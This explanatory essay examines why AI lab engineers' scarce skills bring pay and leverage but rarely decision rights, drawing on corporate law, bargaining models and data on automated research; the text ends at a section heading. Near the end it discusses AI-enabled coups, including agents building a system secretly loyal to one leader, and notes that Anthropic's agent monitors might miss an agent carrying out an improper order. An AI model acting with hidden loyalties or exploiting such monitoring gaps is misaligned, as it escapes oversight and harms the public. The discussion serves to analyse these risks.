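# AI engineers' influence over company decisions: why scarce skills rarely become decision-making power

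## Who runs an AI company and what its technical staff can do about it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the Google unit that builds the Gemini models. Meta competes with all three. These companies depend on a small pool of researchers and engineers to design, train and test the models, and they bid heavily for them. Anthropic has offered base salaries of up to $1.38 million a year, before shares, according to visa filings cited in Business Today's *From engineers to product managers*. Yet executives and directors decide what the company builds, releases and sells. The technical staff seldom do, and they often hear of the decision afterwards.

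Google's agreement with the US Department of Defense is a clear example. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that on Monday 27 April 2026 hundreds of Google's AI researchers were asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's models out of classified military work. Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company did not tell its workers, who found out from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. One DeepMind researcher recalled senior managers repeatedly insisting that Google would not give way to the Pentagon. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in a routine internal newsletter that did not mention the deal. Days later,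 many staff still did not know that the contract existed, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

OpenAI's staff had gone through something similar two months before. The company reached its own Pentagon agreement late on a Friday, and employees were first able to question the chief executive, Sam Altman, the following Tuesday, according to Metz in *OpenAI chief Altman tells staff company has no say over Pentagon decisions*. By then Altman had already announced changes to the agreement's wording. Staff had complained in public and in private, but so had outside critics, and the added language Altman posted covered surveillance but not autonomous weapons, according to Gold (2026) in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. Altman also told the meeting that OpenAI would have no say in how the military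 used the software.

### The chain of authority

US company law determines who may make decisions like these. A large share of big US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and other officers, and the executives direct everyone else. The Delaware Code, in *§ 141. Board of directors*, places the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless its charter provides otherwise. Some AI companies have used their charters to change who elects the board, through extra votes for founders or a special trust, but the board keeps its central role.

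Shareholders own the company but don't run it. They have the most influence when they elect directors each year, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*, a law-school commentary on the Delaware statute. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director, usually without giving a reason. The board alone manages the company day to day, and every other state has an equivalent rule, as Open Casebook notes elsewhere.

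Courts rarely interfere with what a board decides. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they acted with due care and in good faith. This holds even if the decision proves unwise, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. An engineer who thinks a product launch is reckless therefore cannot ordinarily ask a court to overrule the board on that ground.

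Section 141 gives employees a minor role. It protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or employees, but it does not require the board to ask for their advice. Employees can also vote any voting shares they own, but their stakes are small. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so an employee with $10 million of its stock would have owned about 0.001% of the company.

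Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is at will, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). This means an employer can dismiss someone at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason, and the employee can quit on the same terms. The employer can also cut pay or benefits without notice. Contracts can override these rules, but companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with high-level employees. Union agreements usually allow dismissal only for cause.

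An employer still may not dismiss someone out of discrimination, for union activity, or for refusing to break the law, and the US government's *Termination guidance for employers* also lists retaliation against people who report illegal or unsafe workplace practices. These exceptions help an employee who uncovers a fraud much more than one who objects to a lawful contract. Google fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called mishandling of sensitive information, which the three dispute. DeepMind's London staff have somewhat more protection, because British law requires a fair reason for dismissal once an employee has served a qualifying period.

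### Leverage and decision rights

Decision rights are the recognised authority to settle a question, such as whether to release a model or sign a contract. Leverage is the loss a person or group can credibly threaten to impose on the company. Scarce skills are far more likely to give engineers leverage than to give them decision rights.

A head chef who draws most of a restaurant's customers can get higher pay, a better oven and Sundays off, because a rival across the street would hire her tomorrow. The owner can still sell the building without telling her. If she finds out before the sale, she can threaten to leave, and the owner then has to weigh the lost takings against the price on offer. Her threat may change his mind, but the decision is still his, and the threat has little effect if he is sure she will stay or if the price would cover the loss. The shift manager, whom the owner could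 replace in a week, has almost no leverage but has the right to decide who works on Tuesday.

Technical staff at AI companies have decision rights like a shift manager's. They choose methods, design tests and influence hiring. Their authority is limited because a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and executives control the budget. To affect decisions on that scale, staff need leverage, and they need to know about a decision while executives can still change it. Google's researchers had months to argue against military agreements in general, but they had no notice of the one Google signed.

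### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for how people respond when they object to what an organisation is doing. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation through complaint, argument or protest. Dissatisfied customers exit by buying elsewhere, and employees by resigning.

The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers pay more attention to a complaint from somebody who could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries when the service got worse. The people best placed to press for improvement had gone, and the railway went on as before. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, keeps people from leaving before they have tried voice.

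This trade-off is especially sharp for AI researchers with rival offers. Their objections carry weight because they could leave, but leaving removes a critic from the company. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months arguing against the Pentagon agreement and tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The effort failed, and Turner resigned in June 2026, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

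Staff have used several channels, most of which mix voice and exit. Open letters and internal protest are voice, and resignation is exit, although people who resign with a public statement are using both. A threat of mass resignation, like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023, uses the prospect of exit to put pressure on the company while staff are still employed. Staff can also take information to regulators, journalists or outside researchers, who may be able to put pressure on the company that its own employees cannot. A union gives staff a permanent means of voice, and the employer may have a legal duty to negotiate with it. DeepMind staff in London began a union bid in May 2026, after the Pentagon agreement. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through the British conciliation service instead.

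### The decisions in dispute

The disputes are about six kinds of decision: training a more capable model, releasing it, allocating computing power, taking military and government contracts, spending on politics, and making or dropping safety commitments.

Staff have begun to contest the pace of AI training as well as its results. More than 1,000 people backed the "pacing the frontier" petition, one of several letters that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). It can be hard to tell who made a decision about release, even afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and divided the work among senior staff elsewhere. In early August it slowed its next model after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a level the company calls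 critical. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

Researchers need computing power almost daily, because they cannot test ideas without it. At OpenAI they apply to top executives for "credits". The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites people close to the company who said that researchers outside the work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their research. Several senior people left over the shift in priorities towards ChatGPT, among them Jerry Tworek, vice-president of research. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this account and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing power. Whichever account is right, an executive can end a line of research by denying it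 credits.

Military contracts have produced the loudest arguments, chiefly over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but one of the clearer wins for staff concerned political spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages and credited staff with the reversal. Brockman had no signed contract to break and no customer to lose, so this was a weaker test of staff influence than the Pentagon agreements.

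A company's safety commitments include the promises it makes about its own conduct and the rules it asks governments to write. In February 2025 Google removed from its public AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would have barred US states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin objected to the bill's content and to the private lobbying for it, which he said made it very hard for insiders to argue back. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill.

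### Power that staff may not be using

*Researchers United*, published by Brookings in early 2025 and written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff have more power than this picture suggests. Most technology companies can find thousands of people to fill a given role. An accomplished AI technologist had estimated that perhaps 100 people could build a state-of-the-art model, and although that number had since grown, losing such people could still be fatal to a lab. Employees had already used this power in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and their threat to leave en masse brought him back. On this account, staff have leverage but lack organisation, and they could insist on a seat on the board or a formal council to advise executives.

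The essay's author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that when people resign in frustration others take their places, often with similar ideas. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, starts from the same scarcity of skills and blames American labour law for much of the failure to organise. She still believes that tech workers "have more power than they may realise". The writer Scott Alexander has also made a case for organising. Wiblin adds that staff can have influence without organising, because companies fear that employees will come to see them as the villains and that hiring and retention will suffer.

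In October 2026 Curi reported that a small group of researchers held "extraordinary influence" at OpenAI and other leading companies. Staff at OpenAI said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, and it had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. It is uncertain how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said a political backlash was pushing executives the same way. Staff will look more influential than they are when they push for changes that events already favour.

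The Google letter was a harder test. More than 600 employees signed it before the agreement, asking the company to turn down terms that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted. Google agreed to the terms anyway. Someone who shares the Brookings view can fairly reply that signing a letter is not a threat to quit, and that Google never had to find out how many signatories would have left. But that reply assumes the signatories are hard to replace, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May doubted that this would last. The researcher referred to "the little leverage that exists" and said that as automation cut headcounts across the industry, staff were finding it harder to mount the kind of protest that had worked at Google in 2018.

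## What scarce skills buy, and how long they will stay scarce

The DeepMind researcher who spoke of "the little leverage that exists" did not quantify it, but an economic model of pay bargaining gives a rough estimate. The model treats a researcher's pay as the result of a negotiation with the company, and the same calculation gives both the pay and the company's loss if the researcher leaves.

### Pay as a bargain

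The model comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can gain by making a deal, and each has something to fall back on if they fail. Nash proved that only one settlement satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as treating identical parties identically. It is the settlement that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. For pay, economists usually write it as:

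w = O + β(V − O)

Here w is pay and O is the employee's outside option, the best alternative if the present job ends, which for a researcher is usually a rival's offer. V is the extra profit the firm makes with the employee, before paying them, compared with its next-best way of getting the work done. V is high when doing the work another way would lose the company a lot of money and time. The difference V − O is the surplus, which exists only while the employee stays with the firm, and β is the employee's share of it. Nash's conditions make β one half. Later economists let it take any value between 0 and 1, because one side may be more patient or have less to fear from a breakdown in bargaining.

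A hypothetical researcher is worth $50m to the firm over the life of a contract and has a $20m offer from a rival, so the surplus from staying is $30m. If the two sides split it equally, the researcher earns $20m plus $15m, or $35m, and the firm keeps the other $15m. If the researcher leaves, the firm loses only that $15m, because it gives up $50m of value but no longer has to pay the $35m.

Now suppose the firm can sign a military contract worth $200m in profit, and the researcher objects. One resignation would cost the firm $15m and thirteen would cost $195m, so it would sign in either case. The contract stops being worth keeping only when fourteen such people credibly threaten to leave, at a cost of $210m.

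Each of the fourteen researchers would also lose $15m by leaving, since they would earn $20m instead of $35m. The firm would lose the same amount per researcher because of the equal split. Together the fourteen would lose $210m to stop a contract worth $200m, so they would make the threat only if they cared a great deal about the contract or expected the firm to back down before anyone had to resign. The firm could also defeat the threat by winning back just one of them, perhaps with a raise of a few million dollars, which is one reason people seldom make such threats jointly.

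High pay can even reduce leverage. If the rival raised its offer to $40m, the researcher's pay would rise to $45m and the firm would lose only $5m by letting them go. If the offer reached $50m, the firm would lose nothing. A bidding war raises researchers' pay, but unless their value to their employer rises too, it also reduces the firm's loss when one of them leaves.

Some economists would count outside offers differently. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money when one of them could walk away with a fixed amount. The results fitted a rule under which the outside amount makes no difference unless it beats the share the person would get anyway. Under that rule the researcher takes half of the $50m, since $25m is more than the rival's $20m. The firm would then lose $25m per departure, eight departures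 would match the contract, and each leaver would give up only $5m. The result depends heavily on which rule applies, and nobody has tested which one fits AI labs.

The count of fourteen also depends on every departure costing the company the same amount. If the fourteen were most of the only team that knew how to run the company's largest training jobs, their exit might delay the next model by months and cost far more than $210m. If they worked in fourteen different groups, colleagues could cover for them.

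### Why money comes more readily than authority

The surplus can take forms other than pay. A researcher may ask for computing power, freedom to choose projects, or a say in what the company sells, and companies grant the first two much more readily. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported packages of up to $10m and offers of access to thousands of the chips that train models.

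Computing power and research freedom cost a company less than they seem to, because they make the researcher more productive. They also affect only that researcher's work, whereas a right to block military contracts would bind the whole company, including colleagues who favour the contracts. A company can give raises to two researchers who disagree, but it can't give both of them the final say over the same decision. In the example, the researcher also has only $15m to bargain with, while the decision is worth $200m.

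A company could still promise in writing never to sell its models for use in weapons, but such promises leave much unsettled. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) argue that no contract can cover every situation, and that whoever owns an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. They call this the owner's residual rights of control. An employment contract from 2024 may set a salary, a grant of shares and a job title, but it will not specify which government department may use a model that nobody has built yet, so the company decides that later.

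Even a company's explicit promise of resources is weak while the company still controls them. In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control future AI systems. The team never received the promised resources, according to Lazzaro, and OpenAI disbanded it in less than a year. The scarce skills of its co-leader, Jan Leike, had not secured the computing power, but they got him nearly the same job at Anthropic within weeks.

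Hart and John Moore (1990) extended the theory to employees in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. An owner can shut people out of an asset, so people who need the asset to do their work have a reason to please the owner. Researchers at a frontier lab need a huge number of chips, the company's code and data, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). They can take none of these with them when they leave, and only another lab or a very well-funded start-up can give them something similar.

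Hart and Moore also concluded that someone who is indispensable to an asset ought to own it. Some researchers act on a similar idea by founding companies. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how Noam Shazeer helped build LaMDA, Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, in 2021, and quit in frustration when Google was slow to turn it into a product. He then co-founded Character.AI, where the founders could release what they liked. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 seemed to prove Shazeer right about Google's caution. He had a very scarce skill and a strong argument, but they had not been enough to get the product released.

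Employees have more power than their formal rights suggest. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, the superior chooses. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that the superior prefers it to doing nothing. The subordinate therefore gets to choose with probability (1 − E)e.

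Researchers' influence depends heavily on the question, as some invented numbers show. Suppose executives can judge a choice of model design for themselves 10% of the time, and researchers can 90% of the time. If executives defer whenever only the researchers can judge, the researchers control 81% of such choices without any formal right to them. On a defence contract, executives might be able to judge 95% of the time and researchers half the time, which cuts the researchers' share to 2.5%. Technical staff are therefore likely to have the most influence where executives cannot judge a question without them, and the least over contracts and political spending.

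Safety testing belongs to the first group. After the August 2026 cyberattack tests of its Astra model, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in one major type of training fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Test results that only specialists could produce had changed how OpenAI used some very expensive chips. But about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so the total computing power used for that type of training barely fell.

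In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that power comes from access to a critical resource as well as from ownership. An employee who can work with the resource and specialises in it gains skills that the firm cannot easily find elsewhere and that the employee can withhold. A lab that lets a researcher run its biggest training jobs therefore gives that person power without giving them any shares.

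Much of the knowledge needed to build a large model is hard to write down. Chinese researchers call it the "recipe", which covers the size of the model, the mix of data, the training schedule, and the long record of things that failed. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现, reports one recruiter's estimate that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. When one of them joins a rival, the rival gains their knowledge of what failed as well as their labor.

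The same article describes how this kind of power fades. Each engineer who changes companies takes the team's methods along, and some candidates reveal those methods in job interviews before they have moved. Owners also decide who gets access in the first place. Access gives a few people real influence over how a lab builds its models, but it does not give them a vote on who the customers are.

### Pay and movement in 2025 and 2026

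Bidding for AI researchers intensified in June 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began contacting them personally to staff a "superintelligence" laboratory. Meta paid $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang left to run the new lab. In July Meta reportedly offered more than $200m over several years to Ruoming Pang, who led the team of 50 to 60 people building Apple's foundation models, and Pang accepted. 이's article *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, gives these figures and quotes a recruiter's estimate that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can develop a foundation model and put it into use.

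Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100m. People at Meta called that exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved there, denied receiving one. OpenAI nevertheless made counter-offers and revised its pay. Firmer figures come from the accounts of its British subsidiary, whose 110 employees received an average of about $3.1m each in 2025, up from about $1.47m the year before, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Roughly two-thirds of the 2025 amount was in shares. The average includes sales and policy staff, who probably earn much less than the researchers. Across all of OpenAI, share awards averaged $1.5m per employee, Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports. Altman ran the company, but the average British salary, before any shares, was 13.7 times his official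 salary.

In 2024 Google paid even more, a reported $2.7bn, to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and a co-founder, Daniel de Freitas. Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to Kahn. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) warns in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that such deals, which hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the company, can leave ordinary employees with worthless share options. The US Justice Department later opened an inquiry into the Google deal, according to 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*.

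The money did not keep Shazeer at Google for long. In June 2026 he announced a move to OpenAI, and days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday. Kahn links the fall to the departures, but markets around the world were also falling sharply at about that time, so the drop is a poor measure of what the two were worth.

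Neither researcher gave a public reason for leaving. Both were already very wealthy, and both had probably received special Google share options with accelerated vesting. Vesting means that employees gradually come to own shares they have been promised, usually by staying in the job. Slow vesting weakens a threat to leave, because employees who go forfeit what has not yet vested. Google shortened the wait to match offers from Meta and others, which gave its best-paid researchers less to lose by leaving. Kahn thinks Jumper moved because the scientific opportunity looked better at Anthropic, and reports that current and former DeepMind staff often describe its culture as bureaucratic and averse to risk.

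Across the wider market, AI researchers and engineers are moving between companies in every direction, though not in equal numbers. 钟 cites an estimate by the data firm SignalFire that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. Around 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic or Meta within a year. Meta hired 778 research scientists over a year and lost 785, according to data from People in AI that 宁明亮Seerning reports. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, and half of them had been there for less than ten months, as one would expect at a company hiring that fast.

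Meta lost more than two research scientists a day and hired about as many, so it could evidently absorb the loss of a typical one. These numbers don't measure quality, though, and the few scientists who understood a whole training system may have been worth hundreds of the others.

宁明亮Seerning argues that buyers set these prices by asking how much they would lose if a competitor got the person. In the bargaining formula, V would then include the damage a rival could do with the person's knowledge. A researcher who leaves for a competitor therefore hurts the firm more than one who leaves for a university or gives up AI. That is a problem for people who object to the whole industry's direction, because the exit most consistent with their principles hurts their employer least.

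Engineers' motives matter too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Somebody who joined for the money is unlikely to give up $15m over a contract. The same article lists the rapid job moves of summer 2026, including Lilian Weng's. Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in July, citing exhaustion, and two days later was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors and which could make researchers less scarce.

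### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track this. The company used internal records, including Slack messages, to grade its AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. Its model Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

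The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, spent mid-August to late October inside Anthropic assessing how much its AI development had sped up. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, some estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of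 Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted.

OpenAI published its most detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over. The success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of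 AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, well below the $1.5m in shares that the average OpenAI employee received in 2025.

Two of OpenAI's surveys come close to directly measuring how hard its researchers are to replace. One asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. In the other, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer helped by a 2024 model, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports. The questions were hypothetical, but the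 answers came from the people best placed to know, and they imply that an ordinary team member has become much easier to do without.

Daily work shows small signs of the same trend. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, according to the company's September report.

Agents are weaker at deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lacked research judgement and needed close supervision, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would stay better at choosing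 ideas for long. Anthropic had earlier compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee on real tasks from its own office.

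The remaining human work limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on everything else. If agents made the coding instantaneous, the researcher could do at most twice as much, because the other half would take as long as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used this kind of arithmetic in a LessWrong post to question Anthropic's claims about productivity, though Kwa noted that some colleagues at METR disagreed with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a similar guess, that making staff five times faster would only double the overall pace of AI progress. The gap arises because progress also depends on things other than fast labour, including computing power.

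### Whether leverage will disappear

If automation cut the firm's loss from each departure in the example from $15m to $5m, forty departures would cost it $200m, exactly what the contract is worth. The firm would be better off without the contract only if a forty-first person left. Each leaver would give up only $5m, but a group that size is much harder to assemble than a group of fourteen. The table compares this with other invented cases, all with an equal split.

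| Invented case | Value to firm | Outside offer | Pay | Firm's loss per leaver | Leavers needed to match $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50m | $20m | $35m | $15m | 14 |
| Rivals bid more | $50m | $40m | $45m | $5m | 40 |
| Automation lowers value only | $30m | $20m | $25m | $5m | 40 |
| Automation lowers value and offers equally | $40m | $10m | $25m | $15m | 14 |
| A few experts remain essential | $150m | $60m | $105m | $45m | 5 |

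Pay is a poor guide to leverage. The researcher earns $25m in both cases where automation lowers their value, yet their departure costs the firm three times as much in one as in the other. Leverage depends on the gap between the person's value to this firm and their value elsewhere. If every lab automates at once, rivals' offers will fall too, and the gap may hardly change. The researcher would then earn less but still be as costly to lose.

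Leverage can also fall before the automation arrives. Say the firm's $15m loss is spread evenly over three years. If executives expect agents to take over the work after the first year, they will count the loss as $5m, even though the agents cannot do the job yet. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so its executives already have reason to think this way. But they may also believe that the first company to automate research will pull far ahead. In that case, a delay of a few months would be extremely expensive, and the people who could cause one would have more leverage than ever until research is automated.

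That is one argument against the idea that leverage is about to vanish. Another is that as agents take over the easier work, the tasks hardest to automate limit how fast the rest can be done. OpenAI expects those tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort. The few people who can do them would become more valuable. In the table's last case, each is worth $150m to the firm, and five can stop the contract. Five people can meet, trust one another and agree on a demand more easily than forty strangers can.

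The evidence from 2026 supports this reply for a small group but counts against it for most technical staff. People still supplied nearly all the central ideas for new models, and the labs were bidding for those who had them. Anthropic more than doubled its research pool while its model was taking over a quarter of the work, so automation had not yet reduced the demand for researchers there. OpenAI's surveys are bad news for staff who mostly carry out other people's ideas. These staff are also most of the people in any mass threat to leave.

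A small group may not use its power either. The company knows who the five are and can afford to pay each of them well. They probably own a lot of its shares, so they would lose money if it gave up a profitable contract. Some will already be executives. The argument also assumes that the bottleneck tasks stay the same for long enough to organise around them, but Claude's score rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

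Executives will also need less advice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates have real authority because their superiors don't know enough to decide for themselves. An executive who can ask a capable AI to assess a training plan or check a team's safety claims will more often know enough to do so. If executives could judge model designs without the researchers' help half the time instead of one time in ten, the researchers' share of those decisions would fall from 81% to 45%, even if the researchers were as expert as before. This would also affect senior people, including chief scientists such as Jeff Dean, whose standing rests partly on knowing what other executives do not.

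Technical staff can also restrain leaders who want to abuse their position, and this power does not depend on how much the staff's departure would hurt the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes this restraint in its account of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Such leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse, drag their feet or tell somebody, and leaders who expect this hold back. If AI systems can do the work, a leader needs fewer people's consent. The head of an AI company could direct thousands of agents to build a system secretly loyal to one person, or could reserve the most capable models for a few insiders.

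A single objector has almost no effect in the bargaining model but may be enough in this argument, because one engineer who receives an improper instruction can expose it. Automating that engineer's work would remove someone who could refuse the instruction or report it. This would be a more serious loss than a fall in pay, since outsiders often learn what happens inside a lab only because somebody there decides to tell them.

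Staff refusal is easy to overrate as a check, because leaders can replace people who refuse a lawful order, and a large majority of staff may see nothing wrong with the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest a substitute: training AI systems to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, and letting outsiders audit those systems. If the training is sound, this could work as well as human conscience, or better. But the company does the training, so its leaders would have to agree to limit their own power.

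Anthropic's own figures show that few people would now see a problem. In August 2026 automated monitors checked more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person, according to Mint. Anthropic built these systems to catch misbehaving agents, so they might miss an agent that faithfully carried out an executive's improper order.

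## Who takes the decisions: owners, boards, executives and safety committees

Executives can give unpopular or even improper orders because a board of directors has put them in charge. Very few people choose the boards of the leading AI companies. Two founders hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, and one founder holds most of them at Meta. The founders and a trust each choose some of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's.

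### Extra votes at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten, and a Class C share carries none. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own 89% of the Class B shares. On 6 April 2026 Page had 27.4% of all votes and Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). If they agree, their combined 52.7% wins any ordinary vote. Class B shares are an example of super-voting shares, which let founders control a company while owning a small part of it.

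Alphabet's stock plan uses Class C shares, which carry no votes, and in 2026 the board asked shareholders to add 200 million of them to the plan. At that spring's price of about $298, an engineer with $10m of Class C stock would own about 33,600 shares. The same number of Class A shares would give the engineer one in every 420,000 votes.

Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, owned 227,560 voting shares in April, or only 0.0016% of the votes. The board that appoints him consists of Pichai, Page, Brin and seven independent directors, and shareholders elect all ten every year. The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting, and all of them failed. Such proposals usually fail at other companies too, but outside investors there could win if enough of them agreed.

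Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controls the company alone. He has 61% of the votes with a stake of about 13%, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. This shareholder proposal asked Meta to publish how each class of shareholder votes, so that outsiders could see whether ordinary investors disagree with him. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, argued that the request was modest, but it could not pass against Zuckerberg's votes.

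One person with this much control can be easier for staff to influence, if they can reach him. A researcher whom Zuckerberg recruited personally has to persuade only him, but has no one to appeal to if he refuses.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

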